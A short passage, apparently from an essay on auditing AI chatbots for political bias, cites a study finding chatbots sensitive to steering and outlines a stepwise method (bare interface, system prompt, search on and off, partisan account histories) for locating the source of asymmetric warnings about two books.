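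Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that chatbots were "sensitive to steering" and that the traits they associated with candidates shifted over time. That shift is another reason to date the results of an audit.

To find the source of an asymmetry, an auditor could ask the same questions about both books through the bare interface, then with the company's published system prompt, then in a new account on the consumer product with search off and on. If extra warnings about *A Smaller Intake* appeared only with search on, the search results would probably be the cause. The auditor could then repeat the questions in accounts with liberal and conservative histories. This takes much more work than testing only through the interface, and the system prompt step is impossible if the company doesn't publish its prompt.
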